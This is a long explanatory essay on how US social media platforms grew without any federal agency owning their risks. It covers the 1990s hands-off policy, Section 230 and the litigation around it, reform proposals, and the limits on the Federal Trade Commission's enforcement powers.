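# Social media platforms: a privately built technology whose risks no US agency owned

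## How social media platforms grew and what owning their risks would have meant

A social media platform is an online service where users keep profiles, post material and discuss what others post. The platform hosts and ranks these posts. American companies built most of the largest platforms, including Facebook, YouTube and Instagram, while the Chinese company ByteDance built TikTok. As the platforms grew, critics linked them to foreign interference in elections, extremist recruitment and harm to children. Many US agencies had to deal with these problems, and a common complaint is that none of them "owned" the risk.

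Governments usually become responsible for a technology by building it, buying it or licensing it. When a government builds the technology itself, as the United States did with nuclear weapons, a programme office runs the work and answers for it. When it buys from a contractor, procurement officials write the requirements and can withhold payment. When it requires a licence, as the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) does for radio and television stations, an official can refuse one. The US government did not build, buy or license social media platforms. Mark Zuckerberg launched Facebook from a Harvard dormitory in 2004 without asking an agency for permission, because no law required it. The federal government had helped to pay for the early internet, but the platforms came later and ran on private money. Nobody in government had the job of watching them unless Congress or a president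 created it.

### The policy of letting private firms lead

In the 1990s both Congress and the White House chose not to make a federal agency responsible for the risks of online platforms. Representative Chris Cox told the House in 1995 that the FCC would stay out of regulating the internet's content and character, as Fox News recounted in 2026. Cox and Ron Wyden, then also in the House, went on to write Section 230, the 1996 provision that stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of its users' posts.

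On 1 July 1997, the Clinton White House released its own position, *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. Eighteen federal agencies had worked on it under Ira Magaziner, a senior adviser to the president. Magaziner described it as a commitment by government not to act, according to *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997), a newsletter from the law firm Wiley, Rein & Fielding.

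The administration argued that the private sector should lead and that governments should encourage industry to regulate itself. Its main reason was that technology-specific rules would probably be out of date before they took effect, because business models changed so fast. It wanted to prevent licensing requirements for service providers, among other measures. It also warned against assuming that sixty years of rules for telephones, radio and television would fit the new medium. It expected filtering software to let parents do at home what broadcast content rules had done for them, and saw no need to extend those rules to the new medium if the filters worked.

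Clinton turned these principles into instructions the same day. In the *Memorandum on Electronic Commerce* (1997), he directed agency heads to refrain from "new and unnecessary regulations" on internet commerce. He assigned tariffs to the Trade Representative, taxes and electronic payments to the Treasury, and copyright, domain names and the protection of children from unsuitable material to the Commerce Department. The agencies were to report every six months to a group led by Vice President Al Gore.

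The policy did have named leads and a reporting line, so it would be too simple to call this neglect, but the leads had little to enforce. On children, the Commerce Secretary was to encourage industry to develop ratings and filters within a year. The memorandum gave the Secretary no new power to require them if industry declined.

The administration said it would re-evaluate its approach to privacy if industry could not protect people effectively, and it warned that government might have to act on the collection of children's data. Congress did so in 1998 by passing the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA).

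The Clinton White House officials who planned internet policy in 1997 were thinking mostly about shopping. They expected online commerce to reach tens of billions of dollars by the turn of the century. Six Degrees, which Our World in Data's *The rise of social media* (2019) identifies as the first recognisable social media site, opened only that year. The officials set a default of no regulator for the whole internet, not for Facebook specifically, which arrived seven years later.

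### From one million users to billions

MySpace, a site for music and friends that launched in August 2003, was the first platform to reach a million monthly users. According to Chatham House's *Date with history* (2021), it was also the first successful one to pass 100 million. The media company News Corporation bought MySpace in 2005 for $580 million, but by 2012 Facebook had taken its place and MySpace had almost no share of the market. In May 2012, the Associated Press (2012) published Facebook's own counts of its monthly users, which show fast growth even for the industry.

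The best current figures come from Meta (2026), the parent company of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and from Meltwater's *Digital 2027 Report* (2026), which covers all platforms. Meta counts people who use at least one of its apps on a given day. Meltwater counts "user identities", which its partner agency We Are Social cautions may not be unique people. Meltwater's total, equal to 69.9% of the world's population, is therefore better read as an upper estimate.

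| Date | Service | Users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2004 | MySpace | 1 million monthly | Our World in Data |
| End of 2004 | Facebook | 1 million monthly | Associated Press |
| End of 2006 | Facebook | 12 million monthly | Associated Press |
| August 2008 | Facebook | 100 million monthly | Associated Press |
| July 2010 | Facebook | 500 million monthly | Associated Press |
| March 2012 | Facebook | 901 million monthly | Associated Press |
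| Mid-2018 | TikTok | 500 million | Our World in Data |
| 2018 | Facebook | 2.26 billion | Our World in Data |
| September 2026 | Meta's apps together | 3.64 billion daily | Meta |
| October 2026 | All social media | 5.81 billion identities | Meltwater |

The share of US adults using social media rose from 5% in 2005 to 79% in 2019, according to Our World in Data. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,022 US adults in the first half of 2025, 84% said they used YouTube, 71% Facebook and 50% Instagram.

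Facebook grew from 100 million users to 901 million in 43 months. A major federal regulation can take about that long to write, so an agency that started only once the scale was obvious would have finished after the platform had changed greatly. But a diligent regulator that wrote rules in 2006 would have fitted them to MySpace, then the dominant platform, which hardly anyone visited six years later. The Clinton administration had feared roughly this problem. It is a good reason to avoid detailed early rules, but a weaker reason to avoid giving some agency the duty to monitor the platforms.

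### Four tests of a risk owner

"Ownership" here has a specific meaning. A risk owner is a public body that passes four tests:

1. It has a legal mandate, meaning that a law makes this particular risk its job.
2. It can get information from the companies concerned, including information they would prefer to keep.
3. It can compel them to change what they do.
4. Someone at the body has to answer for the result, by name, to Congress, the courts or the public.

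A body can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, a research agency may collect excellent data but have no power to order anything, and a prosecutor may have strong powers but no duty to prevent the next case. Success is deliberately not one of the tests, because a body can pass them all and still fail to prevent harm, as a recent air crash illustrates.

On 4 November 2025 a UPS cargo plane, a McDonnell Douglas MD-11, lost its left engine during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed the three pilots and 12 people on the ground. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a clear mandate to act because Congress has charged it with the safety of civil aviation. Four days after the crash, it issued an emergency directive that barred every MD-11 from flying until its operator had inspected it and made any repairs by a method the agency approved. The order both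 produced information and forced a change. FreightWaves' *More FedEx MD-11 cargo jets return to service, others are retired* reported that the planes stayed grounded until early May 2026, when the FAA let them return after Boeing had developed a new part. UPS retired its MD-11s.

On 24 April 2026 McGarvey (2026), the congressman for Louisville, wrote to the FAA's Administrator, Bryan Bedford, and urged him to ground the MD-11 permanently. McGarvey knew which official was answerable for the decision, although the FAA cleared the plane to fly within weeks.

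The FAA had also missed the danger beforehand. It had granted Boeing's request to extend the interval between required inspections from 19,900 flights to 29,260, according to WTOP News' *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed* (2026). At hearings in May 2026, officials from both organisations admitted that they had misunderstood what could happen if a bearing in the engine mount failed. Jeff Guzzetti, a former crash investigator, said Boeing, UPS, the FAA and a maintenance contractor shared the responsibility. An agency that owns a risk can still fail, and others can share the blame. But the FAA's position made it possible to halt the whole fleet within four days and to examine the agency's own decisions in public.

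Aviation also has a quieter channel for information. Manufacturers, airlines and regulators circulate anonymous incident reports through a system that Mitre, a non-profit research organisation, runs for them. Companies send their reports to Mitre, which eases the fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* credits the arrangement with significant improvements in airline safety. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.)

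### What the First Amendment leaves to an owner

No agency could have halted Facebook posts the way the FAA grounded the MD-11, because the First Amendment forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. Courts apply it even to speech that is false, hateful or extreme. The exceptions are narrow: incitement to imminent lawless action, true threats, defamation, fraud, obscenity, child sexual abuse material and a few others. Few laws that restrict other speech because of its content survive in court, because the government must generally prove a compelling need and a close fit between the law and that need.

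The Supreme Court applied this to the internet in *Reno v. ACLU*, five days before Clinton released the Framework. It struck down a ban on "indecent" material that minors could reach online, and it refused to give the government the extra power it has over broadcasters. So some of what looks like a policy choice in 1997 was also a constitutional limit.

The rule restricts governments, not companies. Facebook may delete a lawful post it dislikes, but a federal agency may not order it to. Officials also may not use threats to get the same result, as the Supreme Court repeated in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024).

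The First Amendment constrains the power to compel more than it constrains the other three tests. Congress could still give an agency a mandate and make its head answer for the results. It could also give the agency access to company data, although some disclosure demands raise their own speech problems. The agency could restrict the collection of personal data and punish companies that break their promises to users. Whether it could regulate design features such as endless scrolling is less settled.

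Ranking, the choice of what each user sees first, would have been the hardest part for an agency to regulate. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court's majority treated a platform's feed as the company's own expression where the company arranges it by its own content standards, but left open whether the same applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Representative Ro Khanna, by contrast, told Fox News that the First Amendment "doesn't protect an algorithm". An agency with authority over ranking would have spent years in court establishing the limits of that authority.

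### A thesis, and a defence of the gap

The claim that no US agency owned the risks of social media needs to be tested for each risk and each agency, and it may be wrong for some of them. The obvious candidate for a partial owner is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that became the regulator by default. It is also possible that no agency owned these risks and that leaving them without an owner was sound policy.

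The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, defends the second view in *Will AI Regulation "Avoid Past Mistakes" or Just Make Different Ones?*. It argues that people who wish Washington had regulated early assume an agreement that never existed. Some want platforms to remove more material, and others want them to remove less. Even where people agree on the goal, as with privacy, Congress has deadlocked over how to reach it. Laws can also backfire, and ITIF cites one against online sex trafficking that put sex workers in danger. It doubts that legislators who cannot settle these questions today could have settled them twenty years ago, when they knew less. Wyden, now a senator, made a more positive case in 2026, saying that the hands-off approach had helped Wikipedia and the newer platform Bluesky to develop.

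ITIF's argument is strong against an agency with power over content but weaker against one with the power to obtain information, because people who disagree about what a better internet would look like can still want to know what the companies know. ITIF concedes that Congress should have passed a national privacy law years ago.

Public opinion helps to explain why so few politicians pushed for regulation while the platforms were growing. In 2015, CSIS notes, 74% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country. Proposing a regulator for such a popular industry would have won few votes. The parties' views began to diverge after the 2016 election. By the time both were unhappy enough to want an agency responsible for the platforms' risks, many Democrats wanted platforms to take down more content, while many Republicans wanted them to take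 down less.

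## Section 230 and the lawsuits it blocked

When no agency is responsible for a product, people who believe it hurt them can still sue the company that made it. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records, and the prospect of paying damages gives it a reason to fix a dangerous design. Section 230 blocked many such lawsuits over harms connected with users' posts. Congress passed it in 1996 with a narrower aim, to let online services remove offensive material without the legal risk that two court rulings had created.

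### Newsstand or newspaper?

Under defamation law, a newspaper that prints a libel is liable as if it had written the words itself, but a newsstand or library is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, what the publication contained. In the early 1990s, judges had to decide whether an online service was more like a newspaper or a newsstand.

In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal trial court in New York treated CompuServe like a newsstand. CompuServe carried a publication called Rumorville, which outsiders wrote and uploaded. The judge found that CompuServe had no more control over Rumorville's contents than a bookshop has over the contents of its books. CompuServe had not known about the disputed statements, so it was not liable.

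*Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) went the other way. A user of Prodigy's financial bulletin board had written that the investment bank Stratton Oakmont was run by crooks and would fail. The bank sued Prodigy for $200 million. (Its founder later went to prison for fraud.) Prodigy replied that it could not possibly read the 60,000 messages its subscribers posted each day. But it advertised itself as a family service, ran software that screened out obscenity, and had "Board Leaders" who deleted messages that broke its rules. The New York trial court held that this "conscious choice" to exercise control made Prodigy a publisher, as the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2021) recounts. (The service is Congress's own research staff.)

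The rulings therefore protected a company that deleted nothing but made it liable for whatever it missed if it tried to remove objectionable posts. Other courts did not have to follow these trial-court rulings, but Congress acted without waiting to see whether they would.

### The clause that kept out the FCC

Chris Cox and Ron Wyden brought their amendment to the House floor on 4 August 1995. The Congressional Record (1995) shows that no member claimed the time set aside for opponents, so Wyden used it to argue in favour. He brought filtering software to show that parents could already buy it. Cox called the Prodigy ruling "backward" and said he did not want a "Federal Computer Commission" with an army of bureaucrats. The House passed the amendment by 420 to 4.

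That version had a subsection (d) that is missing from the law today. Its heading stated that FCC regulation of the internet was "prohibited". The text beneath was slightly weaker and provided that nothing in the Act was to be read as giving the FCC authority over the internet "with respect to content or any other regulation". House and Senate negotiators removed the subsection when they merged their two bills.

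The enacted law does not mention the FCC, so it does not forbid the agency to regulate platforms. The statement of policy that survived favours a free market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation" but assigns no duties. In 2020, when the Trump administration wanted the FCC to issue rules on what Section 230 means, lawyers disagreed about whether it had the power. The FCC administers the Communications Act, which includes Section 230, but as of April 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service, it had played no part in interpreting or applying the section. The FCC failed the first of the four tests because Congress never gave it the job, and the lack of a clause forbidding it to regulate platforms made little difference.

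The Senate had wanted more government involvement, and its bill was the source of the ban on indecent material that Congress enacted alongside Section 230. The Supreme Court struck down the ban, which relied on prosecutors, in *Reno v. ACLU*. Section 230, the part of the compromise that relied on private companies, stayed in force.

### What the section covers

Section 230's title in the U.S. Code is *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. That title reflects the Prodigy problem better than it reflects how courts later applied the law. Subsection (c) contains the protections.

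Under Section 230(c)(1), no provider or user of an "interactive computer service" may "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. That term covers libraries and employers as well as Facebook. Under Section 230(c)(2), a provider is not liable for removing, in good faith, material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. The same paragraph protects companies that supply filtering tools.

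Courts have often applied (c)(1) to a platform's decisions to take content down as well as to leave it up, even though (c)(2) deals specifically with removal. This helps the platforms, because (c)(1) does not require good faith.

The protection stops where the company becomes an author. Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing a piece of information counts as its provider, so a platform can be immune for one item on a page and liable for the next. Subsection (e) then lists the laws that Section 230 leaves alone:

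- Federal criminal law, including the laws on obscenity and the sexual exploitation of children.
- Intellectual property law, which is why film studios and record labels could sue platforms.
- State law, but only where it is consistent with Section 230. The section overrides the rest.
- Laws on the privacy of electronic communications.
- Certain sex-trafficking laws, which Congress added in 2018.

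The Justice Department can prosecute a platform for a federal crime, but Section 230 has no exception for civil cases brought by federal agencies, so it restricts them much as it does private plaintiffs. The FTC overcame Section 230 in two cases, against Accusearch and LeadClick Media, because the courts found that those companies had helped develop the unlawful material. Section 230 also limits state law, so a state that wanted to fill the federal gap could not simply make platforms liable for their users' posts.

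The section does impose one duty. Since 1998, providers have had to tell new customers that parental controls are commercially available.

### How *Zeran* widened the shield

After the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, an unidentified user of America Online (AOL) posted a hoax advertisement for T-shirts that celebrated the attack. It told buyers to phone the home number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the advertisement, and "ask for Ken". Zeran received many threatening calls. AOL took the advertisement down after he complained, but a similar one replaced it. He sued AOL for negligence, arguing that once it knew about the hoax it had a duty to remove the posts, warn its users and screen for repeats.

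His lawyers argued that the new law, Section 230, barred courts from treating AOL as a publisher but still let them treat it as a distributor, like a newsstand that knows what it is selling. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit rejected this argument in 1997. It considered distributors a kind of publisher, and it worried that a service facing liability after every complaint would delete whatever anyone complained about. The court read the section as barring suits over "a publisher's traditional editorial functions", such as deciding whether to publish, withdraw or alter something.

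*Zeran* went well beyond undoing the Prodigy ruling. CompuServe had won in 1991 because it did not know about the libel. After *Zeran*, a platform was generally protected from lawsuits over a harmful post even if it knew about the post and left it up. Other appeals courts largely adopted this reasoning.

Some judges have since said this went too far. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in 2020 that the modest meaning of the text was "a far cry from what has prevailed in court". Robert Katzmann, an appeals judge, suggested in a 2019 terrorism case that Congress might need to reconsider an immunity that now covered activities "undreamt of in 1996".

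### Two claims put through the test

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, hears many of the cases against technology companies. It set out the usual test in *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), under which Section 230(c)(1) bars a claim only if the answer to each of three questions is yes. The table gives the answers for an ordinary libel claim and for *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021).

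In *Lemmon*, the parents of young men who died in a high-speed car crash in Wisconsin sued Snap, the company behind Snapchat. Shortly before the crash, a passenger had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed the car's speed. The parents said that the filter and the app's system of rewards encouraged users to drive at more than 100 miles an hour.

| Question | A user's defamatory post on Facebook | Snapchat's speed filter |
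|---|---|---|
| Is the defendant a provider or user of an interactive computer service? | Yes. | Yes. |
| Does the claim treat it as a publisher or speaker? | Yes. Facebook could avoid liability only by checking or removing the post. | No. The claim rests on a manufacturer's duty to design a reasonably safe product. |
| Did someone else provide the information? | Yes. The user wrote it. | No. Snap built the filter and the rewards. |
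| Result | Section 230 bars the claim, though the victim can sue the user. | The claim can proceed, though the parents must still prove it. |

The answer to the second question was no because Snap could have removed the filter without reading a single message. The Ninth Circuit stated the same idea as a rule in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), where it said that Section 230 bars a claim if the duty in question would require a company to monitor what other people post.

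Section 230 can block one claim and allow another over the same content and the same injury, depending on the legal duty each claim relies on. In *Barnes*, a woman's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her with nude photographs, and a Yahoo employee had promised to have them removed. The court threw out her claim that Yahoo was negligent in leaving the profiles up, because removal is a publisher's decision. But it let her pursue a claim that Yahoo had broken its promise.

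Most of the current dispute is over features that fall between the libel and Snap's speed filter. An endless feed is a design choice, but it would harm nobody if it had no posts. *Lemmon* was an easier case because the dangerous thing on the screen was Snap's own speedometer. In 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers considered the features one by one in the main federal litigation over young people's use of social media. She allowed individual plaintiffs' claims about weak age checks to go ahead but barred claims about endless feeds.

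### What disappeared with an early dismissal

The defendant in a US civil case usually begins by moving to dismiss it. The judge then assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true and decides whether the law offers any remedy. If the case survives, discovery follows, in which each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. Any trial or damages come after discovery. A platform that won on Section 230 at this first stage paid no damages and usually gave up no documents.

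The first thing lost with the blocked lawsuits was deterrence. A manufacturer that learns of a defect can compare the cost of a redesign with the damages it expects to pay. At a Senate hearing on Section 230 on 18 March 2026, Senator Amy Klobuchar gave the example of an exploding washing machine, whose maker gets sued and then makes changes. For harms that Section 230 covered, a platform's expected damages were close to zero. Concern for its reputation, advertisers and users still gave it a reason to moderate content, but only a weak reason to fix harms that outsiders could not see.

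Matthew Bergman, a lawyer who represents families suing the platforms, told senators about a case in which Snapchat's friend-recommendation feature connected a 12-year-old girl with a man who later raped her (Lima-Strong 2026, *Transcript*). Bergman's firm argued that the feature was a design decision. The court dismissed the case, and Bergman said the judge found the result offensive but felt bound to reach it.

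The second loss was evidence, and it may have been the larger one for the question of ownership. Lawsuits against tobacco companies in the 1990s made millions of pages of internal documents public, including material that regulators had never obtained. No agency had a general duty to collect similar documents from social media companies, so discovery was one of the few ways to obtain them. Courts can compel a company to produce information that a risk owner needs, but they could not have been the risk owner themselves, because they wait for someone to sue and have no duty to look for dangers.

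The size of the loss is hard to measure. A study of federal decisions up to September 2009, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that nearly all the rulings that stood came at the dismissal stage or at summary judgment, a later stage when a judge can end a case without a trial. Some of those plaintiffs will have had discovery first. Keller (2026), in *Statement of Daphne Keller*, cites a study of cases in which platforms raised Section 230. Courts relied mainly on the section in 42% of them and found the claims invalid without needing it in 28%, so a good number of these suits would have failed anyway. But neither figure includes the cases that lawyers never filed because they expected to lose.

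### Three steps towards a narrower shield

Congress first narrowed Section 230 in April 2018, two years after a federal appeals court relied on it to dismiss a suit by trafficking victims against the classified-advertising site Backpage. The new law, known as FOSTA, allowed such victims to sue platforms under federal law when the platform's conduct amounts to a trafficking crime, and allowed states to prosecute on similar grounds. It covered both past and future conduct. In the preamble, Congress declared that Section 230 "was never intended" to protect websites that unlawfully promote prostitution. Congress has not amended Section 230 since, and complaints that FOSTA put sex workers in danger have made some legislators warier of adding another exception.

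Nylah Anderson, aged 10, died after trying a "blackout challenge" she had seen in a video TikTok recommended to her. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit allowed her mother's suit to continue in part. Weeks earlier, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court had treated some curated feeds as the platforms' own expression. The Third Circuit reasoned that TikTok's recommendations were likewise its own speech, so Section 230, which covers only information provided by someone else, did not protect them.

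The platforms had asked for First Amendment protection for their feeds, and the court in *Anderson* used that argument to deny them Section 230 protection. One weakness in this reasoning is that choosing what to print, while expressive, is also what a publisher does, and Section 230 protects publishing. If every expressive choice counted as the platform's own information, very little of the protection in *Zeran* would remain. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court had also left open whether the First Amendment protects feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. The Second Circuit had reached the opposite result on recommendations in the 2019 terrorism case, and the Supreme Court considered the question in 2023 but did not answer it.

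The most recent step is the Ninth Circuit's ruling of 10 August 2026. Meta had asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to dismiss claims by state attorneys general, school districts and local governments. She mostly refused, although she found that Section 230 placed "a fairly significant limitation" on the claims. Meta appealed immediately, and TikTok joined the appeal. More than 3,000 federal lawsuits were pending, according to Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026).

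A party that loses a ruling in federal court normally has to wait for the final judgment before it can appeal. A narrow exception covers rulings that would be impossible to put right later, and the standard example is a ruling that denies a right not to stand trial. Meta argued that Section 230 gave it such a right. It relied on a sentence in subsection (e)(3) that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law. The same sentence separately rules out liability, so Meta argued that the words about bringing a case had to mean something more than immunity from liability.

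The Ninth Circuit disagreed, holding that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from suit. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2016. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote that Congress has granted immunity from suit in plain words in other laws, and that it often repeats a point in a law as a precaution. She also noted that the 1995 House version did not contain the sentence Meta relied on. Negotiators added it in the same conference that dropped the FCC clause, and the official report described the changes as "minor modifications", a phrase that would not fit a new right never to face trial.

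The court ruled that it had no jurisdiction to review Judge Gonzalez Rogers's decisions, so it did not decide whether Section 230 bars product-design claims. She had expressed scepticism about some of the claims but let them continue "for now". Meta can raise Section 230 again after a final judgment.

Defenders of Section 230 were nevertheless dismayed. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Cope (2026) argued in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that small services would now delete lawful speech to avoid years of litigation. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) quoted the same court's 2008 warning that websites could face "death by ten thousand duck-bites". In that 2008 opinion, a larger panel of the court said that Section 230 protects websites from "costly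 and protracted legal battles" as well as from liability. The 2026 opinion cites the case on other points but does not address that passage, so the objection has some force.

But the practical change is smaller than these critics suggest. Trial judges can still dismiss a case at the start if Section 230 plainly applies. A company that loses at that stage can still ask the trial judge for permission to appeal early, as Meta did unsuccessfully over an earlier group of claims. In the Ninth Circuit, though, it no longer has an automatic right to stop the case and appeal. EPIC, a privacy group that supported the plaintiffs, pointed out that a party with such a right could drag out a case by appealing each ruling separately.

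### The case for keeping it

The best argument for Section 230 is that weakening it would hurt the largest platforms less than their rivals. Keller, a Stanford legal scholar who spent ten years as a lawyer at Google, suggests this by comparison with copyright, where Section 230 does not apply. The video site Veoh was sued on much the same grounds as YouTube, and both eventually won, but Veoh went bankrupt while YouTube could afford more than $100 million in legal fees.

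Keller also expects platforms to give in to false complaints, because removing a post costs far less than defending it. Under Europe's "right to be forgotten", people have asked Google to drop 7.8 million webpages from its search results, and by Google's count nearly half of those requests were legally invalid. Platforms would be similarly tempted to remove a post that accuses a local politician of corruption, since they can't easily find out whether it is true.

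Even if Congress repealed Section 230, the First Amendment would still prevent courts from holding a platform liable merely for carrying lawful speech, which includes most hate speech and much of the material that promotes eating disorders. It also limits liability for distributing unlawful speech. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a law that held booksellers liable for obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them, because fear of liability would lead shops to remove legal books too.

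This is a good answer to people who blame Section 230 for everything unpleasant online, but a weaker one to Zeran, who complained that AOL knew about a hoax and did too little, or to the parents in *Lemmon*, whose complaint was not about speech. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the First Amendment would probably protect platforms less than Section 230 does. It would also tend to protect them later in a lawsuit, because courts may need discovery to settle questions of fact, such as whether a defendant knew that a statement was false. Defenders of Section 230 fear this delay most, but discovery is also how the public would get to see the platforms' documents.

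### The case for changing it

Brad Carson, a former congressman who now runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told the March hearing that critics fall into two camps. The first thinks that Congress passed Section 230 before anyone understood the issues, and that judges would otherwise have worked out sensible rules case by case. A 1999 case gives this view some support. New York's highest court ruled for Prodigy in another defamation suit under ordinary common law, without needing Section 230. The second camp thinks that the statute was reasonable but that courts stretched it to cover recommendation systems and product design.

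Bergman belongs to the second camp. He told senators that bad moderation "is and should remain" protected, and that he wanted platforms to owe the same reasonable care in design as other companies do. His position is closer to Keller's than one might expect from a lawyer suing the industry. Keller accepts that some design rules, such as limits on data collection, are lawful. She objects to design rules that are really a way to suppress lawful posts, and she wants Congress to leave autoplay, infinite scroll and notifications to the courts for now.

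Bergman and Keller disagree mainly about recommendations. If a platform sends a child a stream of suicide videos she never searched for, Bergman sees a product built to hold her attention. Keller considers the recommendations a decision about which speech to show, and says that a law against promoting lawful speech needs the same justification as a law against the speech itself. Neither *Moody* nor *Anderson* has settled the question.

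### The Senate in March 2026

At the hearing, which marked the section's thirtieth anniversary, members of both parties "largely rejected" repeal, Lima-Strong reported. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Lawmakers Appear Opposed to Full Section 230 Repeal* (2026) gave a similar account. Both reports describe what senators said, since the committee did not vote on repeal. Ted Cruz, the chairman, had once called for full repeal but now feared it would lead platforms to censor more to protect themselves from litigation.

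Brian Schatz, the senior Democrat present, thought it absurd to treat Section 230 as untouchable. He noted that Congress renews the FAA's authority every five years, although flying has changed far less than the internet has. But he was cautious about rewriting the section to permit design claims, because if it already permits them, a new law might suggest that it had not.

There is no shortage of drafts. Members introduced 26 bills to amend the section in the Congress of 2019 and 2020 alone. The proposals now in circulation would change quite different things:

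| Proposal | Effect on Section 230 |
|---|---|
| Text from Senator Warner's office | Removes the shield for content that a platform took payment to carry, and makes the platform prove that the shield applies. |
| John Curtis's Algorithm Accountability Act | Removes protection from platforms that fail a duty of care. |
| Eric Schmitt's Collude Act | Removes protection from platforms that violate users' First Amendment rights through content moderation. |
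| Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute | Makes protection depend on meeting standards for privacy, transparency and interoperability. |

Curtis and Schmitt can both dislike Section 230 without agreeing on a bill, because Curtis wants platforms to take more care over what they promote and Schmitt wants to punish them for taking too much down. Cruz preferred that Congress act without amending the section, and he cited the Take It Down Act as proof that it can. That law, which he wrote with Klobuchar, requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent.

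When Schatz first introduced his own bill, the Internet PACT Act, in 2020, it included an exception for federal civil enforcement, so that a platform could not use Section 230 as a defence against an agency such as the FTC. The exception would have removed an obstacle for the FTC, which was already trying to police the platforms with a law from 1914, but it would not have given any agency a mandate over the risks of social media.

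## The Federal Trade Commission as regulator by default

The FTC came to police social media because its founding law covers almost every kind of business. Congress created the agency in 1914 to stop unfair competition, and in 1938 Congress also prohibited "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". That prohibition is in Section 5 of the FTC Act, which does not mention platforms or privacy. Besides Facebook, the agency had to watch funeral homes, telemarketers and supermarket mergers. Chief Justice John Roberts counted some 80 statutes that the FTC enforces and administers, according to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

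### Why a first offence usually brings no fine

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The FTC can often prove this by comparing what a company promised with what it did. But a company can avoid the charge by promising less. A platform that collected everything and said so in its privacy policy was hard to accuse of deception.

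A practice can be unfair even if the company made no promise about it. Under the statutory test quoted in the legal handbook *Civil Government Enforcement*, the practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury, consumers must have no reasonable way to avoid the injury, and the benefits to consumers or to competition must not outweigh it. The test can apply to a product's design. In 2022 the FTC charged the maker of the video game Fortnite with unfairness for leaving voice chat on by default for children and teenagers. But the agency's policy since 1980 has been that emotional harm does not ordinarily count as substantial injury, which made unfairness poorly suited to complaints about anxiety or body image.

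When the FTC proves either kind of violation, it can order the company to stop but normally cannot fine it for what it has already done. Civil penalties are mostly limited to companies that have broken an earlier order, or a specific rule or statute such as COPPA. In 2025 the maximum was $53,088 per violation.

In 2014 the FTC charged that Snapchat had misled users by saying their messages disappeared, when recipients had simple ways to keep them. Snapchat accepted a 20-year consent order and paid no penalty. Twitter accepted an order over poor security in 2011 and paid its first penalty under that order, $150 million, in 2022.

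There is a decent argument for this leniency toward unfair practices, because "unfair" is vague and a company may not know that a new practice is illegal until the FTC objects. The argument is much weaker for deception, since a company can usually tell whether its own statements are true.

### Rules, refunds and staff

The FTC could get around the problem by writing a rule, because a company that knowingly breaks one is liable for penalties the first time. But under a 1975 law, the Magnuson-Moss Act, and later amendments, a consumer-protection rule has to pass through more stages than most federal regulations do:

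1. The FTC publishes an advance notice, invites comments and sends the notice to committees in Congress.
2. It publishes a proposed rule, with reasons to believe that the practice is prevalent and an analysis of costs and benefits.
3. It holds hearings if anyone asks for them, and interested parties may be able to cross-examine witnesses on disputed facts.
4. It issues the final rule, which opponents can challenge in an appeals court.

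Jeffrey Lubbers, a law professor, calculated in 2015 that rules made this way had taken more than five and a half years on average, nearly twice as long as the FTC's rules under ordinary procedures. In August 2022 the agency began work on a rule about commercial surveillance, the large-scale collection of data about people for profit. The rule had not reached the second stage when the agency's chair, Lina Khan, left in January 2025.

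The FTC also had a reason to be timid. In 1978 its staff proposed to ban television advertising aimed at children too young to understand what an advertisement was, and to restrict advertising of sugary food to older children. Broadcasters, food companies and toy makers fought back, and the *Washington Post* accused the agency of wanting to be a "national nanny". Congress let the FTC's funding lapse, which briefly closed the agency. The FTC Improvements Act of 1980 then halted the children's advertising proceeding and added the advance notice to the rulemaking procedure. The FTC still may not base that rule, or a substantially similar one, on a finding that advertising to children is unfair.

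The Supreme Court took away another of the FTC's powers in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). For decades the agency had sued companies directly in federal court under a provision that allows "a permanent injunction", and judges had ordered companies to repay their customers as well as to stop the conduct. The FTC counted $11.2 billion in refunds over the previous five years. The Court held unanimously that the provision does not let judges order repayment. The FTC can still recover losses when a company breaks a rule. Otherwise, it must first win an administrative case and then prove in court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. In July 2021 the House passed a bill to restore the power, but the Senate did not.

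*AMG* badly damaged the FTC's work on scams, such as the payday loans in the case, but it explains little about social media. The decision came after Facebook had reached billions of users, and people who use a free service seldom have a payment to recover.

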